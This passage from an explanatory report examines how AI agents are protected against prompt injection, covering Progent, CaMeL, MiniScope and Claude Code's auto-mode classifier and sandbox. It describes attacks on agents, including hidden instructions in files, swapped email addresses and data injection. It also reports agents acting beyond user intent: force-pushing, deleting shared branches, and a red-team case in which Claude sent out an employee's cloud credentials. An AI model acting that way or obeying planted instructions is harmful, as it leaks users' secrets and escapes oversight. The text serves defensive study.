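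For small, capped payments, the loss calculation supports AWS's position. If the procurement agent saved $60,000 a year in staff time and a successful attack cost at most $40,000, the company would still save money overall with one such attack every year. That holds only if the company has tested its two-day detection time and blocked the agent's access to suppliers' bank details. For confidential contracts, the case for the agencies' restriction is stronger, because neither a payment cap nor two-day detection would limit the damage from disclosing a supplier's prices to a competitor.

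## Permission rules tested against hidden instructions

Two systems, Progent and CaMeL, limit the damage from hidden instructions by controlling an agent's tool calls. Progent, from three universities, checks every call against a list of rules. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, finalizes the agent's plan before anyone but the user can influence it. Both enforce their limits in ordinary software outside the model, and researchers have tested both on the AgentDojo benchmark.

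### The AgentDojo benchmark

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built four simulated settings for *AgentDojo*: an office with email, calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. The settings contain invented data, 74 tools and 97 tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file. They also include 27 attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing each task with each goal in the same setting gave 629 test cases.

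In each case, the attacker's instructions are hidden in something the agent reads, such as the bill. A program then inspects the simulated bank or mailbox to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a language model as the judge, because instructions that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. The benchmark also measures how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, because an agent that refused every request would resist every attack but complete no tasks. Results depend on the version of the benchmark. *SecOPD* (2026) reports that version 1.2.1 has 949 cases, including 560 in the office setting, compared with the original 240.

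An early defence tested on AgentDojo had the model choose the tools it would need before it read any untrusted text, and removed the rest. This cut the attack success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o to 7.5%, largely because many tasks only required reading while the attacks required sending or changing something. But in 17% of cases, the tools for the task were also enough for the attack. For example, an agent that pays bills needs the payment tool, which an attacker could also use to steal money. A permission rule has to check the recipient to distinguish legitimate payments from theft.

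### Rules about the details of a call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, revised in 2026, describe rules that do this. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and sets conditions on the arguments, which are the details the agent supplies when it calls the tool. A rule for an email agent might read, in simplified form:

```
allow send_email when { to == "bob@example.com" }
```

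Progent lets the agent email Bob but blocks emails to anyone else, because no rule matches those calls. The agent then receives a message explaining the refusal, so it can continue with the rest of the task. Conditions can also cover amounts, the length of a list or a pattern in the text. If one rule allows a call and another forbids it, Progent blocks the call. The check doesn't use a language model, so persuasive text in an email can't override a rule.

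Writing rules by hand for every task would take too long, so a language model writes them from the user's request and the list of tools, before it reads anything from outside. People can add fixed rules that apply to every task, such as a ban on sending customer records by email. The model's rules can't override these bans, so the bans can serve as a permission ceiling like the one in Zhang and Zhang's theorem.

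The rules often have to change as the agent learns more. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. To do so, the agent has to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user on Slack.

| What the agent has just read | Proposed change to the rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The to-do list | Also allow reading recent email, looking up the user's Slack name and posting on Slack | Wider, so it needs approval |
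| The user's Slack name | Allow Slack posts only to that name | Narrower, so it takes effect automatically |
| Recent emails, one with a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger | Perhaps also allow sending email | Wider, so it needs approval |

The model proposes each change, but a separate program called an SMT solver decides whether it is wider or narrower. The solver checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the current rules *P* allow, a proposed set of rules *P′* counts as narrower, or no wider, when:

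*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A change that narrows the rules can take effect automatically, as in Zhang and Zhang's model, because it gives an attacker no new options. A change that widens them may be what the task requires or what an attacker wants. In the example, both the to-do list and the hidden instruction reach the agent in emails, and the model may not be able to tell them apart. Shi and colleagues therefore require approval for any widening, either from a person or under a setting that someone has chosen in advance, so the agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals.

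This guarantee protects the user only if the approved rules are reasonably narrow. Once someone has approved posting on Slack, the agent may post to anybody until the rules name a recipient. A later rule that named the wrong recipient would still count as narrowing the permissions, since the earlier rules already allowed posts to everyone.

### How many attacks Progent stopped

In the main test, GPT-4o acted as the agent and also wrote the rules. Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it, whether or not it was under attack. To imitate a careless user, they had the system automatically approve every widening of permissions, and then they tried other settings.

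| Setting | What happens to a proposed widening | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No Progent | There are no rules to widen | 39.9% |
| First rules only | The rules never change | 2.5% |
| Automatic approval | Progent accepts it | 1.0% |
| Automatic denial | Progent rejects it | Below 1.0% |
| Manual approval | A person reviews it | 0% |

Approving every change was safer than allowing none, probably because only 6% of the proposed changes widened the rules. The other 94% kept the rules as tight as before or made them tighter, for instance by naming a recipient. Automatic approval also let the agent complete more tasks than the first rules alone did.

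The 0% result depends on a very good reviewer. Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer would never allow payments to just anyone and would reject any attempt to add a malicious address. A busy employee might be less careful, although having so few changes to review helps.

Shi and colleagues also left out two of the travel attacks, which removed 40 cases. These attacks tried to steer the agent towards a different but genuine hotel, which Progent doesn't claim to stop. An agent with permission to book a hotel can book the wrong one without breaking a rule. The 1.0% therefore measures how often attackers got the agent to do something outside its task, and is weak evidence of how well it did the task.

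On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9% without any rules written by people. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used a tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate tool. Rules written by people stopped these attacks too, but Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could identify the bad tools without knowing beforehand which ones to trust. A company that keeps a list of approved tools would know this.

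GPT-4o dates from 2024, and some newer models resist the benchmark's attacks much better. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested five models without any defence on three of AgentDojo's settings. The standard attack succeeded in 58.6% of cases against GPT-4o-mini and in 0.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5. A program that generates new attacks raised the figure for Haiku to 1.8%. So few standard attacks succeed against a model like Haiku that rules like Progent's can't prevent many more. They are useful there because they limit what the agent can do when someone finds an attack that works or the model makes a mistake. Shi and colleagues also attacked the model that writes Progent's rules, which raised the attack success rate only slightly.

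Progent can protect only tools whose calls pass through it. A company can install it as a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, without changing the agent's code. But calls to tools built into the agent may bypass the proxy, which would violate the first assumption of Zhang and Zhang's theorem. The agent's own software may not check each call either. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several common frameworks for building agents and found that they controlled which tools an agent had but, by default, did not check whether each use was authorized.

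Parisel points out that Progent and similar systems mainly protect individual agents, so they may miss dangerous combinations of permissions. Shi and colleagues did test Progent on a team of seven agents under one shared set of rules, and it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had previously succeeded. The shared rules worked because all seven agents served the same user. Agents that belong to different departments would be harder to cover this way.

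### A plan that the attacker can't change

CaMeL separates planning from reading. One language model is given the user's request, but none of the material the agent reads, and writes the plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted material and extracts facts from it, but has no tools. This separation comes from a design the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the weakness that CaMeL's designers found in his design and how they addressed it.

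Their example is a user who asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes. The planning model might write:

```
notes    = find_latest_notes()
name     = extract("document Bob asked for", notes)
address  = extract("Bob's email address", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
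```

An interpreter, the program that runs the plan, carries out these steps in order. On the second and third lines, it calls the reading model to find something in the notes. If an attacker has added an instruction to the notes to delete every file, that instruction may mislead the reading model, but the reading model can't delete anything. The planning model never receives the instruction, so the plan still has the same five steps.

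The attacker could instead replace Bob's address with their own. The plan would then run exactly as written but send the document to the attacker. Willison's original design did not prevent this.

CaMeL handles this by labeling data. A label records where a value came from and who may read it, and anything derived from that value inherits the label. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives the example of an address that a model extracts from an untrusted email. The address is still untrusted, even though it now looks like any other address. In the request for Bob's document, `address` and `name` both carry a label showing that they came from the notes.

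Before the interpreter sends the email, it runs a security policy, a short piece of code that checks the values and their labels. The policy might allow emails to the user's contacts and require the user's approval for anyone else. If the attacker's address isn't in the contacts, the user would have to approve it before the document is sent. The user would get the same request for Bob's real address if it were new, because the labels show where an address came from but not whether it is the right one.

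Labels that record who may read a document can let the policy decide some cases without asking the user. If only the user and Bob may read the document, the policy can refuse to send it to anyone else. An attacker could still change the document's name in the notes so that Bob receives the wrong file. The policy would allow this if Bob may read that file too. This would annoy the user, but no unauthorized person would see the file.

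Fixing the plan in advance also rules out some useful work. The agent in Progent's example had to follow a to-do list in an email, and CaMeL's planning model never reads the email. Progent can handle such a task, but only if someone approves wider permissions because of an email's contents. Companies whose agents mostly do predictable jobs will lose less by choosing CaMeL's approach. AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark described in *StepGuard* (2026), tests whether a defence blocks too much by including helpful instructions from third parties as well as malicious ones.

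Planning ahead is harder still for an agent that operates a whole computer. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the most developed version of CaMeL for such agents needed plans with about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to write instructions for many things that might appear there.

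### Outside tests and a successor to CaMeL

CaMeL's designers say it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, in a passage Willison quotes, but they also say that prompt injection is not fully solved. A later test by other researchers supports the second statement. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested three versions of CaMeL in AgentDojo's settings, using an attack that gave agents false data instead of new instructions.

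| Version | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 49.1% |
| Separate planning and reading models, without labels | 25.0% |
| With labels and policies | 23.1% |
| With strict labels and policies | 0% |

In these tests, separating the two models left many of the attacks working, and ordinary labels helped little. Strict labels also track indirect influence. For example, a plan might send a report to Anna if the notes contain the word "urgent" and to Ben otherwise. Neither address comes from the notes, but whoever writes the notes decides who gets the report, so strict labels mark that choice as untrusted. The figures don't show whether CaMeL is better than Progent, because the two were tested against different attacks.

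For this test, the researchers extended CaMeL's policies to cover the agent's final answer to the user. They warn that writing complete policies is much harder outside a benchmark. Strict labels are also likely to mark more harmless values as untrusted, and each mislabeled value may lead to another refusal or question.

CaMeL checks its policies just before each tool call runs, so it can catch a problem in the plan late. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates security alerts and needs approval to disconnect an infected computer from the network. If the plan has no approval step, the agent may do a long investigation before CaMeL stops it. CaMeLoT examines the plan before any tool runs. It maps every path the plan could take and looks for one that breaks a policy. If it finds one, it returns that path to the planning model, which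 can add the missing step.

If a check rejects a plan before it runs, there is no half-finished work to reverse. An early check can also enforce rules about a whole job, such as a requirement to close every incident ticket the agent opens. CaMeLoT doesn't work out exactly how often each loop in a plan will repeat, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. Nikolaou and colleagues also keep CaMeL's later checks, because some facts, such as who may read a particular file, are known only when the plan runs.

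### When the rules themselves are wrong

All these systems can enforce a bad rule perfectly. Suppose a company wants its agent to email only its own staff and allows any address that contains "example.com". The rule would also allow an address at "example.com.attacker.net". Progent's solver wouldn't detect the mistake, because it compares new rules with old ones, not with the company's intent. CaMeL would have the same problem if its policy contained the same pattern.

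Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request can also produce rules that are too broad. If a user asks an agent to "deal with my invoices", a model might reasonably allow payments to any supplier. A request to pay one named supplier $400 leaves much less to guess. PAuth, described in *Beyond OAuth* (2026), tries to authorise only the specific operation a task implies, such as paying a particular amount to a particular recipient. Its developers report that it allowed every legitimate task and blocked every attack in their tests, which included AgentDojo. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that task boundaries can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated request could lead PAuth to authorise more than the user intended.

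*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system that predicts what access a coding task will need before the agent reads any of the project's files. That prediction limits what the agent and any helpers it starts can access. A hidden instruction in the project therefore can't influence the limit, but a poor prediction could leave the agent unable to finish or with access it doesn't need.

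*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring not only the attacks a system blocks but also how often it refuses legitimate actions, how much work it gives users and how much delay it adds. Under progressive autonomy, these measurements would help a company decide whether a limit is worth keeping. They might also show that staff have begun to work around it.

### Asking the user less often

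Progent and CaMeL sometimes leave the decision to the user. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) groups permissions to reduce the number of questions. It uses scopes, the bundles of permissions that services such as Gmail and Slack already offer to outside programs. An agent starts with no scopes. When it submits a plan, MiniScope calculates which scopes the plan needs and asks the user to allow them once, for the current session or permanently, or to refuse. MiniScope keeps the user's credentials itself and blocks any call outside the approved scopes.

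Choosing the scopes can be complicated because several may cover the same action. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 actions can be unlocked in more than one way. MiniScope gives each scope a score equal to the number of actions it unlocks, and chooses the combination with the lowest total score that covers the whole plan. But the number of actions is a crude measure of danger, since a scope that only allows deleting calendars would score lower than one that allows ten kinds of reading. MiniScope can use other scores if a developer supplies them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is always a single best combination. If two combinations tie, one may be riskier.

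Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on invented requests for ten real applications, and also asked language models to choose the scopes. The commercial models found the smallest sufficient set 70–83% of the time, and the open models 20–34%. Most of the commercial models' mistakes granted too much access, which is a reason to check rules that a model has written. Zhu and colleagues also found that ChatGPT's connection to Gmail requested scopes covering 50 actions when 32 would have been enough. The extra access included changing and deleting messages, although the product described the connection as read-only.

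The MiniScope paper does not measure how many attacks the system stops, and the system isn't designed to stop harmful actions within scopes the user has already approved. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to reply to an email that contains a planted request to delete the message afterwards. The agent then asks for permission to send and delete email, and the user refuses. A real user who expected a request to send a reply might approve both.

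To estimate the burden on users, Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests. MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the type of user. For a user simulated by a language model, it asked a quarter as often as a system that required approval for each kind of action. The simulation could not measure how carefully a tired person would read the questions. A user who always chose permanent approval would see only a few questions at the start, and the agent would keep all those permissions in every later session.

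Expertise does not reliably prevent careless approvals. Willison notes that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. Willison is also nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to think about security policies, since he finds them difficult even after two decades in the field. An automatic reviewer, like the one in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, doesn't get tired, but if it is a language model, it can make mistakes that a fixed rule would not.

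## Claude Code: from asking every time to automatic review

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It runs on a developer's own computer, where it can read and edit files, run commands and connect to the internet. At launch, it could read files freely but had to ask before doing any of the other things. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews the riskier actions, and the user sees few permission requests. Auto mode gives the agent no new tools, so it increases the agent's autonomy but not its agency.

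### Why the prompts stopped working

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company could rely on approval prompts because the average Claude Code user is a developer who can read a command and judge its risk. Within weeks, users showed approval fatigue: they saw so many requests that they stopped paying attention to them. Anthropic first reported that users approved about 93% of prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97% (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

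These rates don't prove carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97 requests out of 100 if 97 were harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands. Some of the gap may also come from people rejecting plans because they prefer a different design.

Many users had also turned off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, which can do almost anything its user can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with nearly all prompts disabled. Without automatic review, these users' commands would often have run with no review.

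### Six permission modes

Claude Code's permission modes set which actions need a person's approval. The table summarises the modes in Anthropic's documentation, leaving out some exceptions.

| Mode | What happens without a prompt |
|---|---|
| Manual | Claude reads files in the project and runs commands that only read |
| Accept edits | Claude also edits files and runs common file commands, including deletion, inside the project folder |
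| Plan | Claude explores the project and writes a plan, but can't edit the code until the user approves it |
| Auto | Claude reads files and edits the project, and the classifier reviews most other actions |
| Don't ask | Claude takes only the actions that Manual mode allows or a rule has approved in advance, and Claude Code refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything runs |

The last two modes both work without asking a person for approval. "Don't ask" limits the agent to commands somebody has listed beforehand, which suits an automated test run and follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing access by default. "Bypass permissions" instead lets the agent do almost everything the computer's user could do.

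A company can also write deny rules, which apply in every mode. They resemble a permission ceiling if only administrators can change them. But the rules match the text of a command, so a differently worded command with the same effect may get past them.

### A sandbox in place of some prompts

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox for the commands Claude runs. By default, a sandboxed command can change files only in the current project folder and connect only to approved internet addresses. The operating system enforces both limits, including on any script or program the command starts. Claude has to ask permission for anything outside the sandbox.

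Both limits are necessary. An agent with restricted file access could still send out the developer's SSH keys, which are used to log in to other computers, if its network access were open. If only the network were restricted, the agent could alter the system to escape the sandbox and then go online.

In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. This figure measures convenience, but the company didn't report how much harm occurred with and without the sandbox. There is still good reason to drop these prompts, because a command that can't reach anything valuable can do little harm even if a tired person approves it without reading it.

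The web version of Claude Code goes further by keeping credentials out of the sandbox. To push code, Claude sends a request to a separate program, which checks that the push is going to the permitted branch (a separate line of work in the repository), then attaches the credential and forwards the request. An attacker who took over the agent could misuse the permitted branch but couldn't steal the credential and use it elsewhere.

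Anthropic also describes several ways its boundaries failed. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws that let code from a downloaded project run before Claude Code had asked whether the user trusted it. Another flaw affected Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Cowork could connect only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which it needs to work. A file contained a hidden instruction to upload other files to that service using the attacker's account, and the network control allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic now also checks that each request uses the session's own credential.

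A process outside Claude Code's sandbox decides which commands must run inside it. Anthropic acknowledges that a careless approval can let a command run without the sandbox, so approval fatigue can weaken this protection too.

### What users did with more freedom

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions to learn how much freedom people gave the company's agents. Some came from Claude Code, where researchers could follow whole sessions. Others came from the API, which outside companies use to build their own products on Claude. There the researchers examined 998,481 individual tool calls but could not connect them into sessions. Claude classified much of the data, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying conversations by hand.

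| Measure in Claude Code | Earlier or newer users | Later or more experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20%, for users with under 50 sessions | Over 40%, by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5%, at around 10 sessions | About 9% |
| Length of the longest turns | Under 25 minutes, in autumn 2025 | Over 45 minutes, in early January 2026 |

A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this barely changed. The longest turns, measured at the 99.9th percentile (only one turn in 1,000 lasted longer), became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was growing quickly.

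Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent, stepping in when necessary. The figures fit that explanation, but they also fit less reassuring ones. For example, a user in Manual mode can stop Claude by refusing a request, whereas a user who has approved everything can only interrupt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The study doesn't report how many interruptions prevented harm.

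The experienced users may also have been more willing to approve everything even when they were new. These figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared was a heavy user, averaging about five sessions a day.

The study's most ambitious claim is that models can handle more autonomy than users give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Anthropic points out that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that existing models could already have worked for longer. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly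 five hours.

The evidence is stronger for capability than for safe autonomy. METR's tasks had no real consequences, and a 50% success rate leaves many failures. METR also measured how long a person would need, not how long the model worked, so Anthropic cautions that the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. An agent can also succeed at a task and still delete something it shouldn't have. Its capabilities and permissions therefore need separate decisions, as in ExxonMobil's scheme.

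Users' trust in an agent doesn't prove that the controls are mature. After 750 sessions without a serious mistake, a developer may still have the same untested backups and the same powerful cloud password as on the first day. The study didn't test whether users could restore lost files or revoke the agent's access.

About 80% of the tool calls from outside companies appeared to come from agents with some safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved. Anthropic treats the 73% figure as an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. People were involved in 67% of tool calls for complex work, compared with 87% for the simplest tasks. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but in a sample of this size that is about 8,000 actions.

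### How auto mode reviews an action

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a research preview of a mode that would replace most prompts. It handles each action in a fixed order:

1. Claude Code applies the user's or company's rules. It sets aside any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one approving every Python command.
2. It allows actions that only read, and most edits inside the project folder. Developers can usually undo those edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions of files.
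3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands.

The classifier works in two stages, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A fast first stage outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information more carefully and makes the final decision.

Suppose a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches", and Claude tries to delete branches from the shared repository. The classifier should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer. The classifier then sends Claude the reason for the block, so Claude can look for a safer method.

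The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Claude's explanations therefore can't influence its decision, and instructions hidden in a file can't reach it directly. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to a website for "validation", the classifier receives only Claude's attempt to send them, not the stated purpose. A separate program scans what Claude reads and warns Claude about suspected prompt injection.

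Anthropic tested an early version on three sets of actions.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from its staff's sessions: harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduced needless interruptions but increased misses. Without it, auto mode would have blocked about one harmless action in 12, which would probably have led many users to go back to bypassing permissions. The 17% comes from only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

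In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated the user's general request as consent to the specific action. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and Claude might then force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

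If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes. But it looks for that message again at each check, so the limit may be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guaranteed limit.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user. An unattended run has no user to ask, so the early version ended the run at that point. Now, according to Anthropic's current documentation, the action stays blocked and Claude keeps working. This is more convenient when the blocks are mistakes, but it removes a safeguard against an attacker who controls the agent and keeps trying.

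### From preview to default

Auto mode became available to all Claude Code users on 10 July 2026. On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, although users who had chosen another default could keep it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes members of the Claude Code team saying that almost everyone at Anthropic uses auto mode.

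By late November, auto mode had also become the default for businesses and for customers who use Claude through other companies' cloud services, according to Anthropic's documentation. This applies to recent versions when a person is using the terminal or the VS Code editor. Administrators can turn it off. Organisations with Anthropic's settings for US health privacy law start in Manual mode, as do unattended runs, in which Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program allows it. Anthropic had announced in October that it would extend the default to most Claude apps on the individual and team plans.

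### People against the classifier

To justify the August change, Anthropic compared auto mode with human approval. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

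Testers rejected 143 commands (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both a tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. In this setting, human approval would have added almost nothing as a second layer, partly because people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 13.6% overall.

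Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After at least 50 prompts, they blocked about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the timing at random, so testers who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

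The test environment also gave people little reason to be careful. A developer working on her own company's database has more to lose and knows which files matter. She would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier. That seems unlikely for someone answering dozens of prompts a day, but the experiment can't rule it out for a careful expert who sees only a few.

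A fair comparison would also include harmless commands, since a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-block rate from the earlier test is reassuring, but that test used a different version of the classifier and Anthropic's own traffic. Anthropic also chose the measures, studied its own product, and benefits if customers let Claude work for longer.

A second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a database that a business was actively using. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

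Those figures can't show that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, so people doing dangerous work may have preferred manual approval. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the system flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, the same rates would mean about six seriously harmful manual sessions and seven in auto mode. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind the system flagged, so readers can't tell which mode had more serious harm overall.

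### Outside tests of the classifier

Anthropic commissioned Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so these figures don't measure the miss rate in ordinary work.

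Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% when the latest Claude models ran without auto mode, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. Repeating a scenario also doesn't make it a new one. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent trials, the 3/*n* calculation from the phishing example gives an upper bound of about 4% on the success rate. The attacks had also been tuned against an older Claude model, and an attacker could tune new attacks.

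Trajectory Labs' results for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, are more informative about automatic review in general. When Codex ran GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attack attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. The reviewer evidently helps more when the model is easier to fool. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since changed its reviewer, and that the test did not include either company's own browser protections.

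Anthropic arranged both of these evaluations. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Singapore Management University, separately compared six existing systems, including auto mode. On SABER, a set of 682 coding tasks with a hidden danger, between 14.8% and 21.2% of tasks ended in harm, depending on the system. On tasks where the danger was inside a tool that the agent had to run, the range was 35.3% to 94.1%.

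Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's official software with an agent and a classifier model from other companies, so these aren't miss rates for auto mode as Anthropic supplies it. They were also comparing existing systems with one of their own. Even so, they identify a weakness that a better model wouldn't fix. Suppose Claude proposes the command "make clean", which normally deletes files that the project can rebuild. A file in the project determines what the command deletes. If someone has changed that file to delete the source code, the command looks the same, so a classifier that doesn't read the file can't distinguish the two cases.

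Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, saves a copy of the agent's environment, runs the command with the network switched off, and records which files changed and what the command tried to contact. Another model then compares those effects with the user's request. If it approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy. Caper reduced harmful outcomes to 7.8% on the tasks with a dangerous tool, and blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Caper can undo only changes inside the sandbox.

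### Why the classifier still needs a sandbox

In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 11% of dangerous commands. At that rate, an attacker who controlled the agent would have an even chance of getting a dangerous command through in about six independent attempts. Anthropic therefore describes auto mode as a layer inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one".

A sandbox can also stop harmful actions that nobody recognises as suspicious. In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher persuaded an Anthropic employee to paste a set of instructions into Claude Code. The instructions included ordinary steps and one to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from a genuine user, Anthropic concluded that defences based on the user's intentions couldn't help. A sandbox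 that kept the credentials out of reach or blocked the outside address would have prevented the leak whatever the user asked.

Anthropic has since instructed the classifier never to approve sending secrets outside, even at a user's request. The instruction may catch similar attacks, but the classifier still has to recognise the secret and the destination, whereas the sandbox only has to check whether the address is on its list.

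The new default doesn't guarantee this protection. Auto mode and the sandbox are separate settings, and a session can use one without the other. Even when both are on, the sandbox partly depends on the classifier. According to Anthropic's documentation, a sandboxed command has no network access by default, but Claude can name the addresses the command needs, and the classifier can allow them for that command. If the classifier misjudges a command, it could therefore wrongly approve both the command and its network access. For sensitive work, a company would be safer with a list of allowed addresses that only an administrator can change.

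A sandbox takes some effort to maintain, because each new tool or service may need its own exception. It also can't prevent damage to whatever it lets the agent reach. Claude could still delete uncommitted work in the project folder, so the developer needs a recent copy elsewhere.

### Human approval as a first stage

Many schemes for progressive autonomy begin with a person approving each action, as AWS does in Scope 2 and the Agentic Trust Framework does for Juniors. Claude Code's record suggests that this stage can provide much less protection than its position on the scale implies. If an agent already has broad access and asks for approval dozens of times a day, preventing its most harmful possible action may depend on whether someone is still reading the prompts by the fiftieth request.

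Restricting what an agent can do is a safer way to begin. An agent that can only read a project, or can edit only a disposable copy, can't damage the original when its supervisor stops paying attention. This matters even more for people who can't judge technical commands. Anthropic put the original Claude Cowork in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files, because it didn't expect office workers to evaluate shell commands.

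Anthropic's experiment is a large version of the test suggested for the phishing agent's analysts. A company could run a smaller version on its own staff before treating their approvals as evidence for widening an agent's permissions.

These results don't show that human approval should be dropped entirely. The experiment tested one dangerous prompt among many routine ones, not a rare request to delete a database that comes with an explanation of what would be lost. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. The 39% rejection rate for plans gives some reason to ask people fewer, broader questions. For example, Claude could work without interruption in a sandboxed copy, and a developer could review the combined changes before they reached the shared repository. The experiment didn't test whether people would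 catch more mistakes that way, and a long list of changes can be as tiring to read as a series of prompts.

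## Replit and Amazon: coding agents with access to live systems

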